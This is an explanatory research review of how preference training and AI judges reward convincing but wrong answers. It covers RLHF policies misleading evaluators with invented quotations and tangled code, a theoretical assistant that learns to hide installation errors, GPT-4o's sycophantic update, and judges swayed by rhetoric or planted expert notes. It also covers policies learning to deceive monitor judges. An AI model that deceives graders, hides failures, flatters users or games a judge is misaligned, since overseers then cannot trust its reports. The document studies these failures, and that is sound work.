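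The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests. The programs often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, the original model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but the evaluator rejected it after it failed the first test they tried. The evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed every test they tried but only 26.8% of the official ones.

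No rhetoric was involved in that case. The policy had learned to satisfy the checks that a hurried programmer runs.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, and a similar probe had detected that code almost perfectly. In Wen and colleagues' test, the probe did little better than guessing. The trained model may have had no internal representation that its wrong programs were wrong, although one failed probe is weak evidence of that.

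### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) first tried to extend the experiment. They reran the training on QuALITY with the general reward model and reproduced the original result, in which reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that a trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Even before RLHF, the model released with the paper answered B 88.5% of the time.

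They found the likely reason in the code, which cut every story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage. When they asked GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. Without that information, a policy can do little except guess which option is right and make up a justification.

The reward models were meant to stand in for people, but they had less information than the human evaluators in the final test, who could read the passage. During training, the reward models scored the policy's answer and argument after seeing only the question and its two options, not the story. The task-specific reward model had also learned from data without the stories. It could reward an argument for sounding like the ones people accepted, but it could not check a quotation.

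Chandna and colleagues argue that the paper never mentions these limits. An appendix does leave the passage out of its list of the reward model's inputs, but it also leaves it out of the policy's inputs, so a reader would probably assume the passage was included in both.

They then repaired the set-up. Both the policy and the reward model received the full story, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer texts. The policy now reasoned before choosing an answer, instead of choosing first and arguing afterwards. The new prompts also described a system that marks whether each quotation matches the story word for word. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward rose with it. (A training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%, with an early dip while the policy learned the output format.)

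Because several things had changed at once, they ran an ablation, a test that removes some of the changes to see which ones matter. They kept the new model and prompts but cut the policy's story short again and hid it from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But reward hacking did not return under their definition, which requires accuracy to fall while reward rises.

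This fits poorly with their statement that the two defects entirely explain the hacking. If they did, restoring the defects should have brought the hacking back. The new model or the new prompts must also have mattered. The marking of quotations is a plausible factor, since inventing quotations was one of the original policy's main tactics. Whether the hacking returned also depends on how it is defined. If reward hacking only requires a higher score without better work, the ablation probably still contains some, because reward rose there while accuracy barely changed.

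### What the rerun leaves open

Each repaired run needed eight high-end processors for about three days, which limited how many the team could do. They did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, which produced the 24.1-point headline figure. They reasonably expect the same problem there, since that reward model had no access to the stories either.

The larger omission is that the rerun did not repeat the human study. It measured reward and accuracy but not how often people accept the remaining wrong answers, so we can't tell whether the repaired training made errors more convincing. A policy can become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become more convincing. Suppose the false-positive rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original run with the general reward. Because accuracy rose to 72%, people would still accept fewer wrong answers overall, about 20 per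 100 questions instead of 24, but each remaining error would be harder to catch.

The programming result has held up better. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off for length, and the policy's programs could not exceed 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Even so, in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the effect on APPS. However, the APPS reward came from two easy tests rather than a model of human preferences, so the result is good evidence of what a weak check does to a policy but less direct evidence about RLHF.

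The forum version also includes a reply from the original team. They say they built flaws into the reward models on purpose, to simulate flawed supervision, and never prompted, trained or rewarded the policy to deceive people. They say they withheld the passage because real graders don't have time to check a long article, and because earlier debate experiments had also limited what judges could read. On the shortened stories, they say that truncation is common in popular training software and that companies without a leading lab's computing power may face the same problem.

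The point about hurried graders is fair, but it only justifies withholding the story from the reward model. A realistic simulation of a weak grader would still let the policy read the story, so that it could learn to answer correctly. The earlier debate experiments also gave judges help that this reward model lacked, such as verified quotations. The paper had presented its training as standard practice, and many readers understood it that way. The reply is more convincing on intention, because a reward that happens to favour persuasion differs from an instruction to deceive, even if the set-up made persuasion almost the only thing the policy could learn.

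### When a policy can gain only by sounding right

The two teams' results are compatible. If a policy cannot work out the right answer and its grader cannot check the answer, the policy can raise its reward only by sounding right. When both the policy and the reward model could read the story, correct answers received more reward, and accuracy rose.

Neither team tested a policy that had read the story against a reward model that had not. This happens when an expert reports to a layperson, or when an AI model works for hours and a user reads only its summary. Such a policy could learn to answer correctly, but it would also have more material for a misleading argument. Wen and colleagues' control suggests that the grader's ignorance caused much of the harm, since a policy rewarded for correctness did improve. But the paper does not state how much of each story that policy could read.

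*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this untested situation mathematically. In its model, the policy observes everything that happens, but the person giving feedback observes only part of it. The person forms a belief about the rest and prefers whichever outcome seems better on average under that belief. The person is otherwise a good grader who knows what they want and compares options by the Bradley–Terry formula.

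Let G be the true value of what happened, and G_obs the value the person would estimate from what they saw. Let J and J_obs be their averages over everything a policy does. Ordinary RLHF assumes the person saw everything, so with unlimited comparisons it finds a policy that maximises J_obs, which measures how good the results look.

When G_obs is higher than G, the person overestimates the result, and when it is lower, they underestimate it. Averaging over the policy's behaviour gives

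J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

If the truly best policy and the one that RLHF finds are each suboptimal by the other's standard, the RLHF policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J. Both sides of the equation are then larger for the RLHF policy, so overestimation must be higher, underestimation lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, because the policy gains by looking better than it is. They call the second overjustification, because the policy gives up real value to make a good impression.

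Their main example is an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. To put numbers on it, suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and that the outcomes have these values to the user:

| What happened | What the log contains | True value | Value as the user judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | A success message | 10 | 10 |
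| Installation failed openly | An error message | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −6 | −3 |
| Assistant never tried | Nothing | 0 | −3 |

An empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. The user considers these equally likely, so they value an empty log at −3, the average of −6 for a hidden failure and 0 for no attempt. An assistant that leaves errors visible has a true average value of (10 − 4)/2 = 3, and the user estimates this correctly. An assistant that hides errors has a true average value of (10 − 6)/2 = 2, but the user estimates it at (10 − 3)/2 = 3.5. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide errors, although the user would object if they knew.

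A more suspicious user, who thought an empty log meant a hidden failure more than two-thirds of the time, would rate it below an open error, so hiding failures would no longer improve the policy's rating. A person who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly would give accurate feedback on average, even if they could not see well what it did. Real graders know much less, and the policy keeps changing while they grade it.

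Too much suspicion from users can also make an assistant's output worse. Lang and colleagues give the example of a package that installs silently when all goes well. If the user takes silence to mean that the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to print a long log that the user does not want to read. A model that pads an answer with evidence of its diligence may be responding to a similar incentive.

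When answers are either right or wrong and graders either accept or reject them, average overestimation is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. If approval rises and accuracy does not, graders must be accepting more wrong answers or rejecting fewer correct ones. This follows from arithmetic, and the theorem does not predict how large either change will be. The theorem also describes policies trained to the optimum on unlimited feedback, and it covers graders who cannot see something, but not graders who see it and fail to understand it.

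Developers could in principle correct for graders' limited view if they knew what each grader saw and believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations based on their software examples. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while a version that modelled the person's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the feedback contained too little information, because a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors. The researchers say one of the three successes was partly luck. Nobody has a comparable description of what real graders believe.

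### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Approval can also hide faults in a commercial model, although in this case the fault was sycophancy, not persuasive error. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

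OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

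OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good, and people seemed to like the new model in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

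The trial could not have exposed the problem because it measured approval, which the training had raised. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had a similar limitation, but the researchers in that study also knew the correct answers. The OpenAI case is weaker evidence about causes because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, had changed several things at once, and published no comparison with and without the ratings.

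### Users and paid annotators

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but they doubt that the evidence extends to standard RLHF, which relies on paid annotators. Feedback from users does differ from feedback from paid annotators in ways that matter here.

Users rate answers to their own questions. They may already hold an opinion, want reassurance or be in a bad mood, and agreement can please them when it would not please an onlooker. They usually see one answer and rate it only if they feel like it, without instructions. They may react before they find out whether the advice was any good. Lang and colleagues point out that when the model has searched the web, users can rate its answer without having seen the pages it read.

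An annotator typically compares answers to someone else's question and has less reason to want a particular answer to be true. The developer can also tell annotators to check facts, give them sources and more time, and test them on questions with known answers. But the crowd-workers in Hosking and colleagues' study had instructions to check facts and still overlooked most of the errors in assertive answers.

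Annotators are not always consistent either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer annotation questions without a settled opinion. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the data flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Their examples concern values and harm, where no answer key exists, so they do not show how often annotators misjudge facts.

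The distinction between users and annotators also matters in the disputed experiment, because the general reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, which come from anonymous users judging answers to their own prompts. Those users compare two answers side by side, as annotators do, but nobody trains them or checks their work. Accuracy still rose in the repaired run with a general reward model, so user feedback does not necessarily make a policy less accurate when the reward model has the source text.

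*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which bias in preference data leads to bias in the reward, which then changes the trained model's behaviour. It covers agreement with users, not persuasive errors. Measuring persuasive errors requires a policy and a grader with adequate information, as well as people who judge the wrong answers before and after training. The rerun had the policy and grader but did not include human judges.

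## How AI judges respond to rhetoric

AI judges are easier to test than people because an experimenter can easily repeat a comparison thousands of times. None of the answers in the tests below came from a model trained to please the judge. Such training can find whatever works best on a particular judge, so these tests probably understate how far rhetoric could push a verdict.

### Small shifts in a score

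To test mathematics grading, Hwang and colleagues took up to 100 problems from each of six benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors. Fourteen language models graded the solutions with and without an added persuasive sentence. These sentences were of seven kinds, including flattery, claims of expert approval and appeals to the judge's own past verdicts.

The largest average rise was 8%, or only 0.31 points on a five-point scale. The mean score GPT-3.5 Turbo gave on one benchmark went from 3.88 to 4.19 when the sentence appealed to past verdicts. Most effects were smaller, and some were negative. Claims that most people agreed with a solution lowered the mean score GPT-4o gave on all six benchmarks, by 2.6% to 6.5%. The paper's average effect for each kind of sentence includes only the cases where scores rose, so it overstates the typical effect.

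Larger judges were not reliably harder to sway. Appealing to past verdicts raised the scores given by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 by 1.6% to 3.4%, and those given by the 72-billion-parameter version by 3.0% to 5.4%. Telling the smaller model to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some appeals but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to increase the effect, because the judge often included the persuasive sentence in its justification.

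The judges also scored these faulty solutions generously when no persuasive language was added. The 14-billion-parameter model gave them an average of 3.0 to 3.7 out of 5, depending on the benchmark. Some partial credit may be fair, but failing to penalise the error probably matters more than adding a tenth of a point for flattery.

A small shift matters when the answers being compared have similar scores. A bonus of 0.3 points puts a solution ahead if it trails by 0.2, but not if it trails by 2. Suppose the score differences within pairs of answers follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. Giving one answer in each pair a bonus of 0.3 then changes the winner in 12% of pairs. If the standard deviation is 0.3, it changes the winner in 34%. Answers that one model writes to the same question are often close in quality, so a small bonus can affect many of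 the comparisons used in training.

Hwang and colleagues also had the 14-billion-parameter model compare two sets of solutions. Set A won 36% of the comparisons, set B won 41%, and the rest were ties. When the researchers added appeals to past verdicts to set A, it won 42% and set B won 40.5%. This put A ahead, but almost all of its gain came from ties. On balance, the appeals hardly ever turned a win for B into a win for A.

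### Counting confident mistakes

A judge that is wrong and sure of itself does more harm than one that is wrong but hesitant, at least if anyone acts on its confidence. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. The plain persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which a judge prefers a persuasive false answer to a correct one. The confidence-weighted version is

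CW-POR = (total confidence in wrong verdicts) / (total confidence in all verdicts)

To calculate the confidence in each verdict, the researchers divide the judge's 1-to-5 rating of its own certainty by 5, then multiply the result by the probability the model assigns to the likelier of the two verdicts. In their example, a rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

Suppose a judge makes one mistake with that confidence (0.736) and gives three correct verdicts with confidence 0.4 each. The plain rate is 25%, but the weighted rate is 0.736 / 1.936, or 38%. If the confidences are swapped, the weighted rate falls to 15%. A judge that is equally sure of every verdict gets the same score on both measures. The weighted rate can therefore detect a judge that is surer of its mistakes than of its correct verdicts, but not one that is too sure of everything.

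Agarwal and Khanna tested five open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, all long superseded. Each model explained the correct answer neutrally, argued forcefully for a common falsehood, and then judged between the two texts. They measured how often the judge chose the falsehood, weighted by its confidence. For most models this rate was lowest at word limits of 90 to 120. With longer texts it rose again for some models and stayed low for others. The judges were usually less confident when they were wrong, but Phi-4, one of the largest, was often almost as confident in its mistakes as in its correct verdicts.

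The experiment did not include the same falsehoods stated plainly for comparison, so it cannot show how many of the mistakes persuasion caused. For example, one question was which Spanish football club with "Real" in its name plays in black and white and helped to found La Liga. The answer is Real Unión, but the persuasive text argued for Real Madrid. A small model may well pick Real Madrid whatever the tone of the text, because it has learned little about Real Unión.

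The form of the exchange matters too. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models a counterargument to an answer they had already written. The models adopted the counterargument more often when it came as a reply from a user than when they saw both answers side by side and had to choose. Detailed reasoning made them more likely to give in, even when its conclusion was wrong. This suggests that a judge is safer comparing finished answers than arguing with the model it is grading. (Judges in debates are a separate case, because an opponent can reply.)

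### Reviewers that accept papers they doubt

A judge can notice a problem and still not lower its score. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers about experiments that never took place. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers, and the researchers averaged their scores. To set realistic pass marks, the researchers first had the same models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a major conference. One pass mark matched the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. The other was slightly lower and admitted papers whose scores implied at least a 50% chance that people would accept them.

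The papers used five kinds of manipulation, separately and all together. Papers that exaggerated their results did best, with 67% reaching the stricter pass mark and 82% the lower one. Papers that made selective comparisons did worst, at 32% and 49%. Papers that relied on polished, consistent presentation passed at rates of 44% and 59%.

At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern in 31% to 52% of the papers, depending on the manipulation. Most of these concerns came from o3, yet o3 still gave acceptance-level scores to 26% to 52% of the papers it had flagged. For o4-mini, this share was as high as 100%, but it flagged at most 8% of the papers in any group, so these figures are probably based on only a few papers.

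The researchers then required each review to say whether the paper looked fabricated. On a mixed set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share that drew a concern from at least one reviewer rose from 57% to 86%, but the share that reached the stricter pass mark also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the extra acceptances may have gone to real papers, but the reviewers did not become stricter as they gave more warnings.

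o3's warnings were not very informative, so accepting a flagged paper was less contradictory than it looks. In the mixed set, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones. A flag therefore less than doubled the odds that a paper was fabricated, and rejecting every flagged paper would have thrown out almost half the real ones. The reviewers needed to detect fabrication better and to tie their scores more closely to their concerns.

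BadScientist is also only partly a test of rhetoric, because most of its manipulations supply false evidence, which can mislead a careful reader too. The reviewers could not run experiments, and a paper with excellent results would deserve acceptance if the results were real. Two studies come closer to isolating presentation because they started from existing papers. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), having an AI model rewrite 60 papers raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. The rewriting changed more than presentation, however, since it added interpretations that the experiments did not support. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) describes rewriting papers in opposite directions, for example to make the same evidence sound stronger or weaker. The framing of the evidence and the claims of novelty affected the overall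 score most.

### Scoring the conclusion instead of the argument

The judges discussed so far were too easy to persuade, but judges can also be too hard to persuade if they score an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ConvinceQA, which contains 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims. Some of the claims are matters of opinion, and others are misinformation or harmful stereotypes. Fifteen language models rated how persuasive the arguments were, from 1 to 7.

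The clearest cases are single sentences that give no reasons. A model rated "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" 1 out of 7, but with "not" inserted, the rating rose to 6. Human raters gave both sentences a 1, which is right if the ratings are meant to measure how well each sentence argues. Across the models, the average gap between such pairs reached 3.4 points, over half the range of the scale. In the mathematics test, the largest average rise from a single persuasive sentence was about a sixteenth of the range.

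In 88% of the inflated ratings the researchers analysed, the AI judge wrote that the sentence offered no support, but still gave it a high score because the claim was generally accepted. The researchers tried four versions of the instructions, including one to judge the rhetoric regardless of agreement. None removed the bias for misinformation or harmful claims, and instructions to judge independently made it worse in 35% to 43% of conditions.

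To test whether the models were just rewarding truth, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Soriel Anvik, so that there would be no facts about him, and trained a small model on 1,002 documents praising him. Its rating of the bare sentence "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its ratings of some strong arguments against him fell from 7 to 1. These are the most striking examples, and the average shifts were only about one point in each direction. Training on hostile documents had the opposite effect. A model's belief can therefore change how it rates an argument even when the belief has no factual basis.

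Preference training may strengthen the effect. In the open model Tülu 3, the average gap on misinformation rose from 2.4 points before preference training to 3.3 points afterwards, and stayed roughly unchanged after a later stage of training. The preference stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The pattern may not hold for other models.

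For many grading tasks, this bias is useful. A judge deciding whether an answer is correct should use what it learned in training, and it should reject an eloquent case for drinking bleach. The bias does harm when the judge is supposed to grade the reasoning, or when what it learned is false. In one test, Gemma 2 9B scored well-written essays 3.4 points lower when they reached a harmful conclusion, while for Llama 3.1 8B the difference was only 0.24. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in question answering, where judges given a reference answer to grade against produced unreliable scores when the reference contradicted what they had learned in training.

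### How one judge can make both errors

A judge can be both gullible and stubborn, because it can give too much weight to rhetoric and too little to reasons. By the standard of Bayes' rule, the judge should start with the odds that an answer is correct before reading the argument, then multiply them by how many times more likely the argument would be if the answer were correct than if it were wrong.

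Suppose a judge gives a correct answer only a 10% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9. It then reads an argument that is 20 times as likely to exist if the answer is right as if it is wrong. The odds should rise to 20 to 9, a probability of 69%, and the judge should accept the answer. But if the judge gives the argument only half its proper weight on a logarithmic scale, it multiplies the odds by about 4.5 instead of 20. The probability then reaches only 33%, so the judge rejects the answer.

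On another question, the same judge gives a wrong answer a 45% chance of being correct. The answer includes a false claim of expert approval. The claim should have no effect, but the judge multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the probability to 55%, and accepts the answer. A cue that provides no evidence can therefore change the verdict when the judge is unsure, even though a sound argument can fail to do so when the judge is confident in a wrong answer.

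A test that only adds persuasive sentences to wrong answers would give a perfect score to a judge that ignored arguments altogether. A test needs good arguments as well as bad ones to measure both how often a judge is swayed by bad arguments and how often it ignores good ones. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) measures both errors for opinions, using online discussions in which the original poster recorded whether a reply had changed their view. It reports how often a model accepts replies that did not change the poster's view and how often it recognises those that did. However, a reply that persuaded the poster was not necessarily a good argument. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same tension in legal decisions, where a decision-maker should be open to compelling arguments without being too easily swayed. Hard legal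 questions often have no answer key, so it is difficult to say which changes of mind were mistakes.

### Judges from 2026

The judges in the mathematics, override, BadScientist and ConvinceQA tests were small or have since been superseded. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the same tests on two judges from an earlier generation and five current ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each judge compared a better and a worse answer, then compared them again after a change that should not have mattered. The table shows how many more verdicts per 100 changed than when the researchers simply repeated the question.

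| Change to the comparison | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
| Most people supposedly prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 |
| Padding in the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 |
| Padding in the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
| Invented citation in the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |
| Emotional tone in either answer | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |

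The newer judges largely ignore position and popularity, and they penalize several features that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded. Adding an invented citation to the better answer made them choose it 32 to 39 percentage points less often, and rewriting it in an emotional tone made them choose it 55 to 77 points less often. These features no longer help a wrong answer, which is an improvement, but they can make a good answer lose to a worse one.

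Some of this punishment may be sensible. The citations were fake and sometimes absurd. One attributed a remark about a bird leaving its nest to Nelson Mandela, and a judge is right to distrust an answer that invents its sources. The emotional versions, written by GPT-4-Turbo, may also have been less clear than the originals. In the tests of tone, both answers reached the correct result and differed mainly in clarity, so a changed verdict did not mean the judge had accepted a false answer.

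Cheaper judges can bring back the weaknesses of earlier ones. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much as a current language-model judge. Two of these are built on Qwen3.8-27B. A claimed majority changed 26% and 27% of their verdicts, compared with 6% for Qwen itself. The probabilities also help show which verdicts are most likely to change. Excluding emotional tone and citations in the better answer, which overturned even confident verdicts, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9.

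Judges that can check work with tools can still be swayed by an appeal to authority. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that could run code and query databases to check another model's work. The researchers added a note to the judge's instructions saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the one the judge had given without the note. This overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task. In one case the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied correctly, but deferred to the expert and failed the work anyway.

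In 67% to 75% of the two Claude models' harmful reversals, the judge investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, then overrode it. Asserting a verdict in the note had far more effect than asking the judge to check for a problem. A policy cannot normally write in its judge's instructions, so the size of the effect there is weak evidence of what a graded answer could achieve. Placing the note in the record of the work, which a policy could more plausibly influence, had roughly half the effect.

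A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews cut the share of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts that a note reversed from 18% to 5%. But it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected from 30% to 12%. Whether the warning helps therefore depends on how accurate the judge is before it sees the notes. If a note contradicts every verdict, a judge that starts with 80 of 100 verdicts correct ends with about 72 correct without the warning and about 78 with it. A judge that starts with only 50 correct ends with 56 without the warning and 53 or 54 with it.

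## Training against an AI judge, and judges that answer first

When a judge's verdicts are the reward, a policy can learn which errors the judge accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on its own verdicts and checked the results against an answer key not used in training. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%.

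### Two rounds of self-grading

The questions came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with numerical answers. In each round, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, each with a final number and brief working. The same model then judged the answers one at a time, seeing the question but no reference answer. It gave each a score from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as acceptance. Its instructions were to grade strictly and to solve the problem itself.

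Whenever the judge accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, the two formed a preference pair, and DPO trained the model towards the accepted one. After each round, Zhou checked the model's answers to 1,319 other questions against the answer key.

The model's accuracy was only 20% because Zhou had switched off its step-by-step reasoning when it answered as the policy. With reasoning on, it solves 93% of the same problems. The experiment therefore pairs a policy that usually fails with a judge that could have caught nearly all its errors.

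A control used the answer key instead of the judge to choose the preferred answers. Accuracy stayed roughly flat there too over two short rounds of training, even with perfect verdicts, so the judge's mistakes probably did not hold the model's accuracy back. The control does support Zhou's conclusion that the rise in acceptance came from the judge's verdicts and not from the training algorithm.

The effect was also inconsistent when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. Acceptance rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three runs but did not rise in the other two, and accuracy hardly changed in any of the five.

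### How large the judge-truth gap can get

Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate, and t its true-positive rate, the share of correct answers that it accepts. The judge's pass rate is then

pass rate = a × t + (1 − a) × f

Subtracting a gives the judge-truth gap:

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t)

The first term is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are correct but rejected. Zhou's starting model had an accuracy of 0.209, and as a judge it had a true-positive rate of 0.964 and a false-positive rate of 0.651. These rates give a pass rate of 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716, which matches the observed value. The gap was 0.507, and nearly all of it came from accepted errors.

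The gap is largest when a judge accepts every answer. Then t and f are both 1, and the gap equals 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. After training, the gap was about 0.74 out of a possible 0.80, so the judge must have accepted at least 92% of the wrong answers, and more if it rejected any correct ones.

A policy that is right 95% of the time can have a gap of at most 5 points, however many wrong answers its judge accepts. This is only an arithmetic limit and does not predict that a policy will reach it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) first taught a small model to produce occasional non-answers of kinds that some judges accept, then trained it against seven AI judges. The model learned to exploit its judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones. Their training method rewards an answer for scoring above the average of other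 answers to the same question. On a hard problem, an accepted non-answer is often the only answer that scores above zero, so it gets a large share of the credit.

Some judges don't over-reward answers during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reward was a judge's probability that an answer was correct, adjusted to make such probabilities match actual accuracy. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy. This is a counterexample to the idea that training always inflates a judge's verdicts, but the adjustment may not be the reason, because rewards from the comparison judge without it also stayed below true accuracy, by 9 to 13 points. A hundred steps may also be too few for inflation to appear, since in a check by Lyu and colleagues, the policy began exploiting a deliberately gullible judge only at step 150.

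### Why more judges did not help

Many of the trained model's errors also convinced judges that had not rewarded them. Zhou showed the errors to judges from two other model families, Llama and Gemma. In one run, the strictest of the three judges accepted 57% of the wrong answers. All three agreed in accepting 55%, and the average over three runs was 65%. A larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters accepted 77% of the errors.

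Training had created much of this agreement. For 255 questions, all three judges accepted the new model's answer but had not all accepted the old model's. For 117 of these, none of the judges had accepted the old model's answer.

The judges' shared blind spots explain only a small part of the failure. Each judge accepted most of the wrong answers on its own, so even if the three had erred independently, they would have unanimously accepted 47% of them. For example, three independent judges that each accept half of a policy's errors will unanimously accept 12.5% of them. If training makes the errors more plausible and each judge then accepts 95%, they will unanimously accept 86%.

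Making unanimous agreement the training reward did not help either. Accuracy did not change, but the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The 14-billion-parameter judge, which had no part in the reward, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

Panels do filter out ordinary errors. Zhou also had three judges read programs by an untrained policy. Individually, the judges accepted between 26% and 60% of the wrong programs, but they unanimously accepted only 16%. That is still more than twice the rate expected if their errors were independent.

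Other research has found the same dependence among judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula for correlated votes, ten such judges carry about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or 3.5, independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges from seven model families was hardly more accurate than its best member. Using judges from different companies only partly solves the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate models made more similar errors.

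A stronger judge can also fail as an outside check. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against small judges and monitored them with a much larger one, gpt-oss-120b. When the small judges gave a score directly, the policies' scores rose during training but gpt-oss-120b's ratings eventually fell, so the monitoring worked. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, gpt-oss-120b's ratings rose too, which made the training look very successful. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to deceive judges. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred one 8-billion-parameter policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

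### Committing to an answer

The judge in Zhou's experiment could solve most of the problems itself but did not use this ability when it read another model's solution. It still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers after being told more firmly to work out the answer and reject whatever it was unsure of.

Zhou then required the judge to write its own answer before comparing it with the candidate (the answer under review). The candidate passed only if the two matched. The judge could still see the candidate throughout, but it now accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers. This test used only 128 questions, and the policy got roughly 90 of them wrong, so 1.2% is about one answer. A larger test on all 1,319 questions supports the result. It hid the candidate until the judge had answered, and the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

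The method also worked as a training reward. Over three runs, the answer-first judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate on the same questions rose from 65% to 89%. The answer-first reward therefore prevented a false appearance of progress, but accuracy again stayed flat.

There is a simple reason why this works. A wrong candidate can pass only if the judge independently gives the same wrong answer, which requires the judge to be wrong. Therefore

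false-positive rate ≤ 1 − (the judge's own accuracy)

A judge that solves 93% of the problems should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The actual rate is lower because two models that both make a mistake in a calculation often get different numbers. The ordinary judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, which it could not have done if it had solved each problem independently, so the candidate must have influenced it.

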